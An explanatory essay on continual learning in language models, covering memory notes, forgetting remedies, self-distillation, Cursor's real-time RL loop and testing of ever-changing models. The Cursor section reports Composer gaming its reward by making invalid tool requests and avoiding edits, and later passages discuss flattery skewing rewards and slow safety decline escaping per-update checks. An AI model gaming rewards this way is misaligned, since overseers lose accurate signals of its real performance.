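The accountant's assistant might do better work if it wrote down Monday's correction and looked it up on Tuesday. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a very similar idea. All three researchers work at The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. Their agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every request four times, and its weights never changed.

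The researchers compared three versions of an agent. The first kept nothing between attempts. The second was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson from that. The third was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The lessons were rules such as "when the customer wants this, do that", which the agent could search for in later conversations.

The open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections also raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 requests on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. A frozen model can therefore use feedback on its work to improve, at least when the same situation recurs and someone supplies the right answer.

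The agents learned how to handle particular requests but showed no sign of getting better at banking in general. All 97 requests came up once before any came up again, so by the end of the first round the memory held lessons from dozens of other requests. Even so, the agents did about as well on first attempts as those without memory.

Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each request depends on its own policy rule, so experience with one can't help much with another. They deny that the memory just stores answers, since the simulated customer words things differently each time and the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. They also found that one model could use rules another had collected, though both were working on the same 97 requests. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's.

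Stored lessons didn't make the agents reliable. After solving a request with the help of corrections, Mistral solved the same request on its next attempt only 65% of the time. The agents also received perfectly accurate feedback, which few workplaces could provide. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once.

These gains are consistent with the poor results for memory systems in *Continual Learning Bench*, because the two studies used different baselines. Tablan and colleagues compared memory with no memory, and by that standard every memory system in *Continual Learning Bench* helped too. Asawa and colleagues also compared memory systems with keeping the whole history in the context window. Notes are much better than nothing, but they usually lose some of the information in the full history.

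Astra's scores under the two harnesses fit this explanation, and so does an experiment in *EdgeBench*. Opus 4.8 could keep files on disk in every run, but it still scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. But more context isn't always better. In Earthborne Rangers, only the Claude Fable models benefited significantly from keeping more context before compaction, and GPT-5.5 did much better with less.

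For the accountant, notes would be a weaker substitute for a year of conversations too long for any context window, because the agent has to choose what to write down before it knows which details will matter.

### Why the tests disagree

The results differ partly because some come from older models. The early failures at Earthborne Rangers and all the results in *Continual Learning Bench* come from models older than Astra and Opus 5.5. But in results that appeared in July 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both made steady progress in *EdgeBench* and none in the first version of EBR-bench. That difference must come mostly from the tests, since the models were the same.

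In *EdgeBench*, an agent returns to its own half-finished work, receives frequent feedback, and keeps its best score even if later attempts go wrong. In Earthborne Rangers, the agent has to start each new game with only its summary and notes, and it may finish a whole game with little indication of which decisions were mistakes. A bad final game also counts against it. Reusing a good draft is much easier than turning experience into a strategy and then carrying out that strategy in a new game.

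The tests also differ in how closely the practice resembles the scored work. Agents do well when they can continue the same piece of work, and stored corrections help when the same request comes up again. The gains are smaller and vary greatly between tasks when the next problem is only related to earlier ones, as in *Continual Learning Bench*.

Asawa and colleagues separated the gain on the first problem after conditions change, such as a new poker opponent, from the gain on the problems that follow. A high gain on the first problem means the agent carried over something useful before receiving any new feedback. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on that problem. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most, although it adapted less well afterwards. Plain context may therefore have the best average partly because it picks up recent patterns well, while notes are better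 at preserving older ones.

Patel doubts that current systems can carry knowledge into a changed situation. The evidence is limited because the tests last for hours or for tens of problems, while his video editors improved over months. As of late November, Astra and Opus 5.5, the two models that had done best at learning new games, had no scores on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the test that measures this ability most directly.

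## Whether a model's weights can keep changing without damage

The agents in the tests above lost information whenever they had to condense it into notes. Developers could avoid that by training what the agents learn into the model's weights. The technique is as old as neural networks, but it can damage the skills a model already has (catastrophic forgetting) or its ability to learn more (loss of plasticity).

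### How new training erases an old skill

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. Suppose training on A sets both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. The network outputs 1 for B, so training on B alone raises w₁ to 3. w₂ doesn't change, because its input is 0 and it has no effect on the error. The network now gets B right, but it outputs 4 for A instead of 2.

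The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 give the right answer to each. Training on B didn't reach that solution because B's error doesn't depend on w₂. Large networks can also run short of capacity, but the order of their training data alone can make them forget long before that.

### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, each example of A would push both weights down and each example of B would push w₁ back up, until the weights settled at 3 and −1. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained a language model on one task after another. The model retained 19.3% of the first task after five more without replay, and 84.8% with it.

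Replay still doesn't match training on everything at once. In the same work, a model that learned 3,000 facts together recalled 61.2% of them, while one that learned them in sequence with replay recalled 31.0%. Replay also requires developers to keep the old data, which gets harder as tasks multiply and may be impossible if the data belongs to a customer.

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data during the new training. It slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes out the quantity that training tries to make small:

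L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on A are to that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

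In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to task A. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of task B, training stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and both answers are off by 1. Training can't reach the solution that suits both tasks because the penalty scores each weight separately, ignoring that w₁ can safely rise if w₂ falls by the same amount. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covered only two tasks, and that later work questioned whether the penalty suits longer sequences of tasks.

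Another remedy lets the weights move but limits how much the model's behaviour changes. Developers add a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities for the next token differ from the old model's. This is already common in RL training of large language models. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models learn seven tasks in a row, describes it as critical for stability. But the penalty only directly protects behaviour on the kinds of text where the developer measures the difference. If that is only legal documents, training could still shift the model's answers about chemistry.

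Developers can also freeze the original weights and train only a small added module. The usual method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table of weights. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a typical module has 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the number of weights in the table. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, but while it is attached it can affect every answer. A single module trained on many tasks can also lose what it learned from the early ones, and a system with a separate module for each task needs a way to choose which one to use.

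Liu and colleagues restrict the changes further. Their method starts from a compressed release of a model, in which each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. Training moves a weight only within the range that rounds to the same value, so rounding again restores the released file. Goodhart worries that customers trust models that stay the same. The method partly answers this, since a company could always return to the version it had tested. But the updated model still behaves differently, so the old test results don't cover it.

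<br>

The largest model they updated this way had 27 billion weights, and they ran the longest sequence, six tasks with replay, on one with 8 billion. In that sequence, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned of every earlier task. But the share it learned of each new task fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other. This is loss of plasticity, although the method may be part of the cause, because each update uses up some of the room that rounding leaves. Liu and colleagues also found that the first run lowered the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning by 13.7 points.

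### What scale and pretraining have changed

AI researcher Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), thinks the field spent years on the wrong problem, that of new training erasing what a model learned earlier. The data differ dramatically between the stages of a language model's training, and these models wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before.

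He attributes this mostly to network size. Earlier researchers trained small networks, some with only a few layers, on many tasks. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change different weights, so they interfere less. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with size. Some apparent forgetting is also shallow, in that the inner layers often still contain what the network needs for the old task, and retraining only the output layers can restore the skill.

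Loss of plasticity also has partial remedies, which language models already use. Normalization layers keep the signals inside the network within a steady range, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero so they don't grow too large.

The argument from training stages is convincing for a handful of stages that developers plan and test carefully, but less so for a model that learns from new lessons every night for years. Transformer's claim that forgetting is as inevitable as ever can also be true of training on a narrow task without protection against forgetting. Still, known remedies reduce forgetting and larger models forget less, as one would expect of an engineering problem.

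Lampinen thinks the real deficit is that earlier learning does too little to speed up later learning. A language model has trained on far more tasks than any person, yet it doesn't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that practice should allow.

Models often learn a new task well in the context window, but Lampinen sees no general recipe for carrying the result into later work. Notes and retrieved documents take up limited space in the window, and developers can't train a model on every conversation it has. He thinks a combination of these methods might be enough, in which case the main obstacles are cost and practicality. Otherwise, researchers must remove the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights, which would make the deficit at least a research problem. Brains have no such boundary, since their connections change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime.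 Lampinen adds that an AI system may not need continual learning to reach a particular goal, such as a new result in mathematics.

### Teaching the model what its context taught it

The accountant's assistant followed her rule on Monday because her correction was in its context window. Self-distillation uses the informed model to train the uninformed one:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a task along with extra information, such as a worked example or the accountant's correction.
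2. Another copy, the student, gets the task alone and writes an answer.
3. At each token of that answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If this works, the assistant will file client dinners correctly on Tuesday with an empty context window. The student trains on its own answers, so the training changes it less than copying someone else's text would. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that this method greatly reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It also depends on the model being good at in-context learning, because the student can't learn the extra information from a teacher that can't use it.

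*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) used a longer sequence of subjects to compare a form of self-distillation called SDPO with GRPO, a widely used RL method. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. The SDPO model improved faster, reaching 56.4% in mathematics against the GRPO model's 44.7%. After training on the remaining subjects, however, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its score for using software tools was 9.9%. The GRPO model learned less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

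SDPO hurt performance most on tasks that were close to the new one but not close enough to benefit. For the accountant, training on client dinners might make the assistant worse at filing staff dinners. A self-teacher corrects every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole attempt, so self-distillation has many more chances to change behavior that was already right.

### Models that write their own training material

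A raw document is often poor training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model learns to rewrite information into a form it can learn from. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. If the copy does well, training makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

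In SEAL's best-known result, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer on ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The success rate was 20% without the RL stage and zero with in-context learning alone. But the experiment used only 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, all chosen because a small model with 1 billion weights could solve them under the best settings. The result shows that a model can get better at choosing its own training, but not what share of ARC puzzles SEAL would solve in general.

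The evidence from factual questions is broader. A model read a passage, trained on it, and then answered questions without seeing it again. It got 31.9% right before any training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the passage, and 46.7% with SEAL. SEAL's score was 43.2% when the model trained on 200 passages together. The largest model in these tests had 7 billion weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let the model design its own kinds of self-edit, and found that older models often failed to produce usable ones. Stronger models might gain more from the idea. SEAL takes a lot of computation, though, because it trains and tests a separate copy of the model to score each self-edit. For the puzzles, it did this 15 times per training task.

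SEAL's puzzle experiment builds on test-time training, which adapts a model's weights to the problem it is solving. Given a puzzle with a few solved examples, the software makes altered copies of the examples, briefly trains the model on them, then has it attempt the unsolved part. Other methods train the model on similar texts from a database, or have it answer repeatedly and reward it for giving the most common answer. Most methods discard the weight changes afterwards, which protects the model's old skills but means it learns nothing for next time. Newer ones keep the changes from one task to the next, so they are a form of continual learning and carry the same risk of forgetting.

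### Nested Learning and "sleep"

Google's Hope design, which kept most of what it had learned of one rare language while learning another, comes from *Nested Learning* (2025). The idea behind it is that a Transformer has memory at only two speeds. Its attention mechanism takes in every new token but loses everything when the session ends, while its other layers keep what they learned in training and never change after release. Hope adds speeds in between by passing information through a chain of blocks:

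output = block_k( … block_2( block_1(input)))

Each block collects corrections and applies them at its own interval. If the first block updates every 1,000 tokens and the second every 10,000, the first changes ten times as often.

A fast block can still lose its contents when it updates. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a stage during which the model takes in no new data and moves recent lessons into more stable weights:

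1. When a fast block is due for an update, the software calculates its new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small module to the next, slower block.
3. The model in its current state acts as the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights and the added module, and training adjusts only the module until the student reproduces the teacher's output. The module thereby absorbs what the fast block is about to lose.
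4. The software applies the update and clears out any older modules in the fast block.
5. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice material and learns which material improves it, much as SEAL does.

On the factual questions, the full method scored 48.9%, compared with SEAL's 46.7%. Without dreaming, the part that resembles SEAL, it scored only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from dreaming. The full method reached 80% on ARC puzzles, but again with only 8 test puzzles. On the AIME, a school mathematics competition, it beat the original model by 5.4 points on one year's problems and 0.9 points on the next year's.

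Tests of forgetting give stronger support for moving lessons between blocks. Behrouz and colleagues report that their method beat elastic weight consolidation at learning new categories of text in sequence, using models with up to 8 billion weights. Hope also did well in the test with two rare languages, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of them. But two languages are a very short sequence, and each sleep uses additional weights in the slower blocks, while a real system would have a fixed number of them.

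### Which changes need new weights

An assistant can learn some things without changing its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, under four kinds of change. Two methods edited only the model's instructions, four trained all its weights, and two used compressed memories or temporary updates.

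For the first kind of change, the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn: using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA, which improves a model's instructions through trial and error, raised the finance score quickly but lost almost all of that gain once the subject changed to biology. Only a form of self-distillation finished at or above its starting score in all three. Its teacher was the model as it stood after the previous subject, with no extra information, so it worked more like a KL penalty than like the method described above.

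GEPA kept rewriting one set of instructions, so its edits for biology replaced those for finance. This failure doesn't show that finance needs new weights, because a company could save the finance instructions and load them when a finance question arrived. That would require a good system for storing and retrieving instructions, and new weights are one way to avoid needing one.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In the main results, self-distillation halved the model's score on facts that had stayed the same, and GRPO seemed the best way to learn new facts without harming old ones. However, many of the "changes" were only formatting edits. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the damage and most of the learning disappeared. GRPO and a related method improved the score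 on the last batch of changed facts from about 0.17 to 0.22 out of 1, while ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation taught the model essentially none of them. None of the eight methods could look up the current article, which would be the obvious solution for a fact that changes every month.

Slow trends suit weight updates better, because the lesson is spread thinly over thousands of examples and is hard to write down. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. On later years, self-distillation eventually reached about 62% accuracy, while the instruction-editing methods got worse. But each year had only 50 test reports, and the last result can cover only one year, so this could easily be luck.

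In the final test, an agent had to complete chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving a larger model a written playbook raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40%, though it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

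### When an agent learns from its own attempts

The models in that comparison learned from prepared data. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from their own work and its results, which is closer to learning on the job. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a set of file-management apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task and was scored only on these. It could then learn from them before the next task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

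An agent that learned nothing between tasks succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Keeping whole past attempts in the context window raised this to as much as 49.4%. Without that history, updating a small LoRA module with GRPO raised the success rate to 37.0%, while using SDPO instead lowered it slightly. Combining the history with GRPO gave the best result, 51.6%. Adding GRPO improved the average under all four ways of managing the history, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points.

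These agents mostly needed knowledge of a particular environment, such as where the code was or how an app worked, and the context window supplied it well. The exception was the database, where GRPO alone did about as well as the best use of history. The history also made the agents there more likely, as they gained experience, to submit an answer without first running a query to test it.

GRPO restored some of these checks. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people and request the money. An agent with only its history requested $31.25 from each roommate and stopped. An agent that had also trained with GRPO requested the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before finishing. The first agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and the second in all 16. Mirtaheri and colleagues do not claim that the extra checking caused the improvement. Still,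 it is plausible to keep facts about the workplace in the context window and working habits in the weights. For example, the accountant's rule about client dinners belongs in a note, but the habit of checking the totals before submitting a report may be worth training.

This is also relevant to Lampinen's complaint. Experience with earlier tasks clearly gave the agents a head start on later ones in the same setting, but the main scores don't show whether it made them faster at learning an unfamiliar one.

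### Cost, size and length

Notes need no training and are available immediately, but the model has to process them every time it uses them. Training requires computation at each update but then takes up no space in the context window. In the experiments of Harrington and colleagues, each round of training on 500 examples took up to an hour on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The instruction-editing methods ran on commercial services and cost $1,000 for the whole project, including development. A large company with one model to update could easily afford either approach. Repeating the training for every customer would cost far more, though customers with small added modules could share the frozen part of the model. The section "Whether deployment can become the main source of training" discusses the separate problem of the supply of suitable data.

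Liu and colleagues updated a model with 27 billion weights, but SEAL, the sleep method and the two comparisons of notes with training changed the weights only of models with 9 billion or fewer. Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion. If Lampinen is right about size, the largest models should forget less than these did. More worryingly, the tests were short. The weight updates covered two to six stages, or a few dozen tasks in one setting, whereas an assistant that trained every night would be updated 365 times in its first year.

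## Whether deployment can become the main source of training

An assistant that trained every night would need a steady supply of new training data. So far developers have relied mostly on text that people wrote, examples from paid specialists, and simulated workplaces. The assistant's own work is another possible source, since it covers the tasks customers actually assign and grows with every customer. But most of that work has no label showing whether it was good.

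### The "Era of Experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for this source. David Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is the critic of language models from an earlier section. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human-generated data that could improve a strong system. That data also can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. In their view, a system that learns from the results of its own actions avoids both limits, because its data improves as the system improves.

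Their example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using software that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this to the rest of the world. Agents would have one continuous stream of experience instead of separate sessions. A health assistant, for instance, might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and recommend something that brings no benefit this week but helps by the end of the year. Agents would act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

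Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened after the system acted. In much of today's training, an expert reads an answer and decides whether it looks good. Silver and Sutton think this limits the system, because it can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They would rather train a recipe assistant on feedback from someone who has eaten the cake.

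A single measurement would make a poor goal, since an agent that maximised steps walked could damage someone's knees. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a second network that combines measurements into one reward based on the user's aim, which for "improve my fitness" might include heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reports of satisfaction would adjust this network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of automatic learning. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, the blogger barisdeniz objects that the essay doesn't explain which measurement should take priority when two conflict. The objection is fair, though Silver and Sutton offer the scheme only as a sketch.

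"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is more favorable to existing methods than Sutton was in his later interview. It argues that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. It also counts adaptation inside the context window as learning from experience, so its proposal doesn't strictly require the weights to change.

Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which has announced funding, computing power and staff but no results. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and confirmed six senior hires in September. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will use Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. As of August, the forecasting company FutureSearch had found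 no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from Ineffable, and its median forecast for a first public result was February 2028.

Ineffable doesn't plan to learn from customers, at least at first. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes an agent that starts without pretraining or imitation and learns "in a world built to teach it". Success in that world wouldn't show that a deployed assistant can learn from its job. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, starts from what he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call the "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital summarises it, the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If that is right, an agent trained in a built world would still have a lot to learn after release.

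### A five-hour loop at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already trains a model on what its customers do. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the loop for Composer, the company's own coding model:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work, which yields billions of tokens of data.
2. Software turns those responses into rewards.
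3. Training adjusts the model's weights towards behaviour that earned more reward.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting data on the new version.

One round of Cursor's training takes about five hours. Cursor works this fast because RL is most stable when the data comes from the model being trained. An older version made different mistakes, and training on those can overcorrect the current model.

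Deployment also gives a model real programmers to work with, and they are much harder to simulate than their computers. Cursor can build a good copy of a programmer's computer, although Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake one.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, an edit survival rate of 80% would rise to about 82%. The gains are small but useful. Cursor doesn't say how many updates produced them, so the results can't show whether gains accumulate over successive updates.

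The loop also rewarded two tricks. Cursor was throwing out any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise code that Composer hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was dropping and changed the reward.

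Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for tricks that annoy people, but a trick that pleased them could go unnoticed for a long time.

Deployment isn't yet the main source of Composer's ability. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor credited the model's improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. Real-time RL may be one of those methods, but the model was already good at programming before any Cursor customer used it.

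A loop like this would also do little for the accountant, because it trains one set of weights for everybody. Her remark about client dinners would be a few words among billions, and other firms may want the opposite rule.

### Lessons without a reward function

At Cursor, engineers decide how much each kind of response is worth. In many workplaces, feedback comes only in words, such as an error message or a complaint, and the developer can't rerun the job on the customer's systems. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 paper from Microsoft Research, proposes a way around both problems. The model reads logs of its own attempts one at a time and adds a few general lessons to a list after each.

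Self-distillation, with the list in the teacher's context window, then moves the lessons into the weights. Training tries to make this quantity small:

L = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | e, x, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is a log up to some point, y is the reply the student writes next, |y| is its length in tokens, and e is the list of lessons. The sum adds the KL divergence between the two copies at each token t. The student only writes one reply to a recorded situation, so training doesn't need the customer's systems. The updated model is then redeployed and produces new logs.

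Dong and colleagues tested this on two small grid games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes. A model with 1.7 billion weights completed 7.3% of the test maps at first, 23.8% with the lessons in its context window, and 31.1% after training on them. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, the same two steps raised a model with 4 billion weights from 7.5% to 18.2% and then to 21.4%. Training on the raw logs instead of the lessons left it at 7.8%. The Frozen Lake model's score on a separate test of following instructions hardly changed.

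Training lessons into the weights worked better than putting the same lessons in the context window, which supports the optimists who doubt that notes are enough. However, each round of training also used at least 1,280 game samples, so the student practised on situations that the notes didn't cover. The Frozen Lake model reached 22.7% when it trained on lessons from a larger model, compared with 31.1% when it trained on its own lessons. This gap could make it harder to pass experience from one kind of model to another.

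The games are easier to learn from than office work, because the software accurately reports after every move whether the player hit a wall, fell into a hole or reached the goal. The method doesn't need a reward function, but it does need quick, accurate feedback.

### Learning from an episode that happens once

GRPO, the RL method from the previous section, compares several attempts at the same task, but a real customer has a given conversation only once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", reuses each conversation to get more out of it.

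Their system stores every conversation, with a score, in a replay buffer. A training program running alongside the agent draws random batches from the buffer and updates a small LoRA module, which the system loads into the working model without stopping it. A conversation stays available for a fixed number of updates. By then the model has changed, so the software weights each token by

ρ = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

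If the earlier model gave a word a 10% chance and the current one gives it 20%, ρ is 2. The software limits the effect of values far from 1, so an old conversation can't keep pushing the model in the same direction.

In the test, a model with 8 billion weights had to follow complicated instructions while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before any learning, the defender resisted in 27.2% of cases. Putting examples from earlier conversations in its context window didn't help, and the rate ended at 24.1%. After learning from 100 scenarios, two standard RL methods reached 43.9% and 49.0%, and SDPO reached 75.2%. SDPO also forgot roughly half as much as the version that used examples in context.

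SDPO did poorly in two of the comparisons in the previous section. It may have done better here because all 100 scenarios were of one kind, and Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of that kind. Damage to the model's other skills wouldn't have shown up.

With one of the standard methods, keeping conversations in the buffer for reuse improved results for up to 25 updates, but training collapsed when they were kept for 50. Training with SDPO did not collapse at 50. The system also depends on a program that scores each conversation, which is easy to write when it checks a rule about passwords but hard when it has to judge legal advice.

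### Outcomes that arrive late or mislead

Composer usually gets a response within an hour, but a misfiled client dinner might be discovered only in a tax inspection a year later. By then, a developer on Cursor's schedule would have released about 1,750 newer versions, and the old log might be of little use for understanding the current version's mistakes. Someone would also have to trace the penalty back to one filing among thousands of decisions.

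Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. That helps with tasks that take hours. For longer delays, Silver and Sutton want to revive value functions, which RL systems use to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation. A system can learn whenever its estimate changes. For example, if a reviewer questions an expense report, the estimate drops, and the system can adjust long before an inspector arrives.

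Value estimates worked very well in backgammon, where a program can play as many games as it needs to make them accurate. Silver and Sutton say researchers still have to develop value estimates for long, unfinished streams of experience. Learning from feedback that arrives within the hour therefore looks like an engineering problem, while learning from outcomes that take a year is still a research problem.

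More computing power doesn't shorten the year-long wait either. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this, since waiting for drug trials, for example, would slow down an AI that was improving itself. A developer with a million customers could collect a million slow outcomes at once, but would still have to wait for them.

Quick feedback can be wrong. A programmer may delete a good edit because the plan has changed, or keep a bad one because nobody has noticed the bug. Averaging over many sessions cancels random errors, but not those that consistently favour the same behaviour.

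Users who like flattery would cause that kind of error. Users send fewer dissatisfied messages when a model does better work, but also when it sounds more confident or praises their plans. An accounting assistant that never questioned a doubtful receipt might get excellent ratings until someone inspected the accounts. Grounded rewards are a partial remedy, because flattery doesn't affect whether a program runs. But Silver and Sutton would let users' satisfaction adjust the reward network, so flattery could slowly distort the reward. They compare their approach to how people revise goals that someone has gamed, and they accept that it offers no guarantee.

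### Private data and separate weights

Some of the most useful experience belongs to customers who can't share it. The Microsoft method needs no access to a customer's systems, but it still trains on logs of what happened in them. A law firm's logs would contain its clients' secrets, and a model trained on those logs might repeat the secrets to someone else.

A firm could avoid this by training a copy of an open model on its own premises. The CLaaS experiments needed only two of Nvidia's H100 chips, one to run the model and one to train it. But the firm would have to do without the leading closed models, and the developer would learn nothing from the firm's work. Patel expects developers to offer discounts for permission to train on customers' sessions, and other customers might accept them.

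Training separately for each customer would solve the accountant's problem, but each customer would then need different weights. Patel's estimate of a hundredfold loss of efficiency applies to a single user with a personal set of weights. Small modules such as those in CLaaS should be much more efficient, but it is unclear how many years of a firm's habits each can hold. Training also remains expensive, since CLaaS used as many chips for training as for serving. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would spread the cost over many employees.

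### Testing a model that keeps changing

Cursor tests every version of its model before release because old test results don't cover new weights. This is practical when software can run all the tests, but outside experts need more than the five hours between versions to search a model for dangerous behaviour.

Frequent testing can also miss slow decline. Suppose a developer rejects an update only if it scores more than half a point below the previous version on a safety test. A hundred updates that each lowered the score by a tenth of a point would all pass, and after three weeks on Cursor's schedule the score would be ten points lower. The developer can prevent this by comparing every update with one fixed reference version, but only for behaviour that the test measures.

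The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The researchers want a person to approve each model made this way. On Cursor's schedule, that would mean nearly five approvals a day for one model, or nearly five thousand a day if each of a thousand customers had a separate module.

Silver and Sutton reply that a fixed model is risky too, because the world changes. A model that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change course. They concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. Developers could also collect experience continuously but release a new version only after the kind of monthly inspection that Patel prefers. The delay would lose some of the benefit of fresh data, and that benefit is why Cursor updates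 so often.

### What developers sell

None of the largest developers appears to sell a model whose weights keep updating as customers use it. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI's newest models in late November 2026, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, came out as numbered versions with a model card, which describes a model and its tests. In early December, he still called Astra 6.2 the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. A developer that releases numbered versions could still train on customers' sessions between them, but customers would have to wait for the next version to benefit.

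Google has come closest in its published research. On 27 October it publicised the "sleep" method described in the previous section. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the method works within a fixed design and under training rules that people set. The article says the method could be used in a product, and warns that nobody outside Google would see when the model's knowledge changed.

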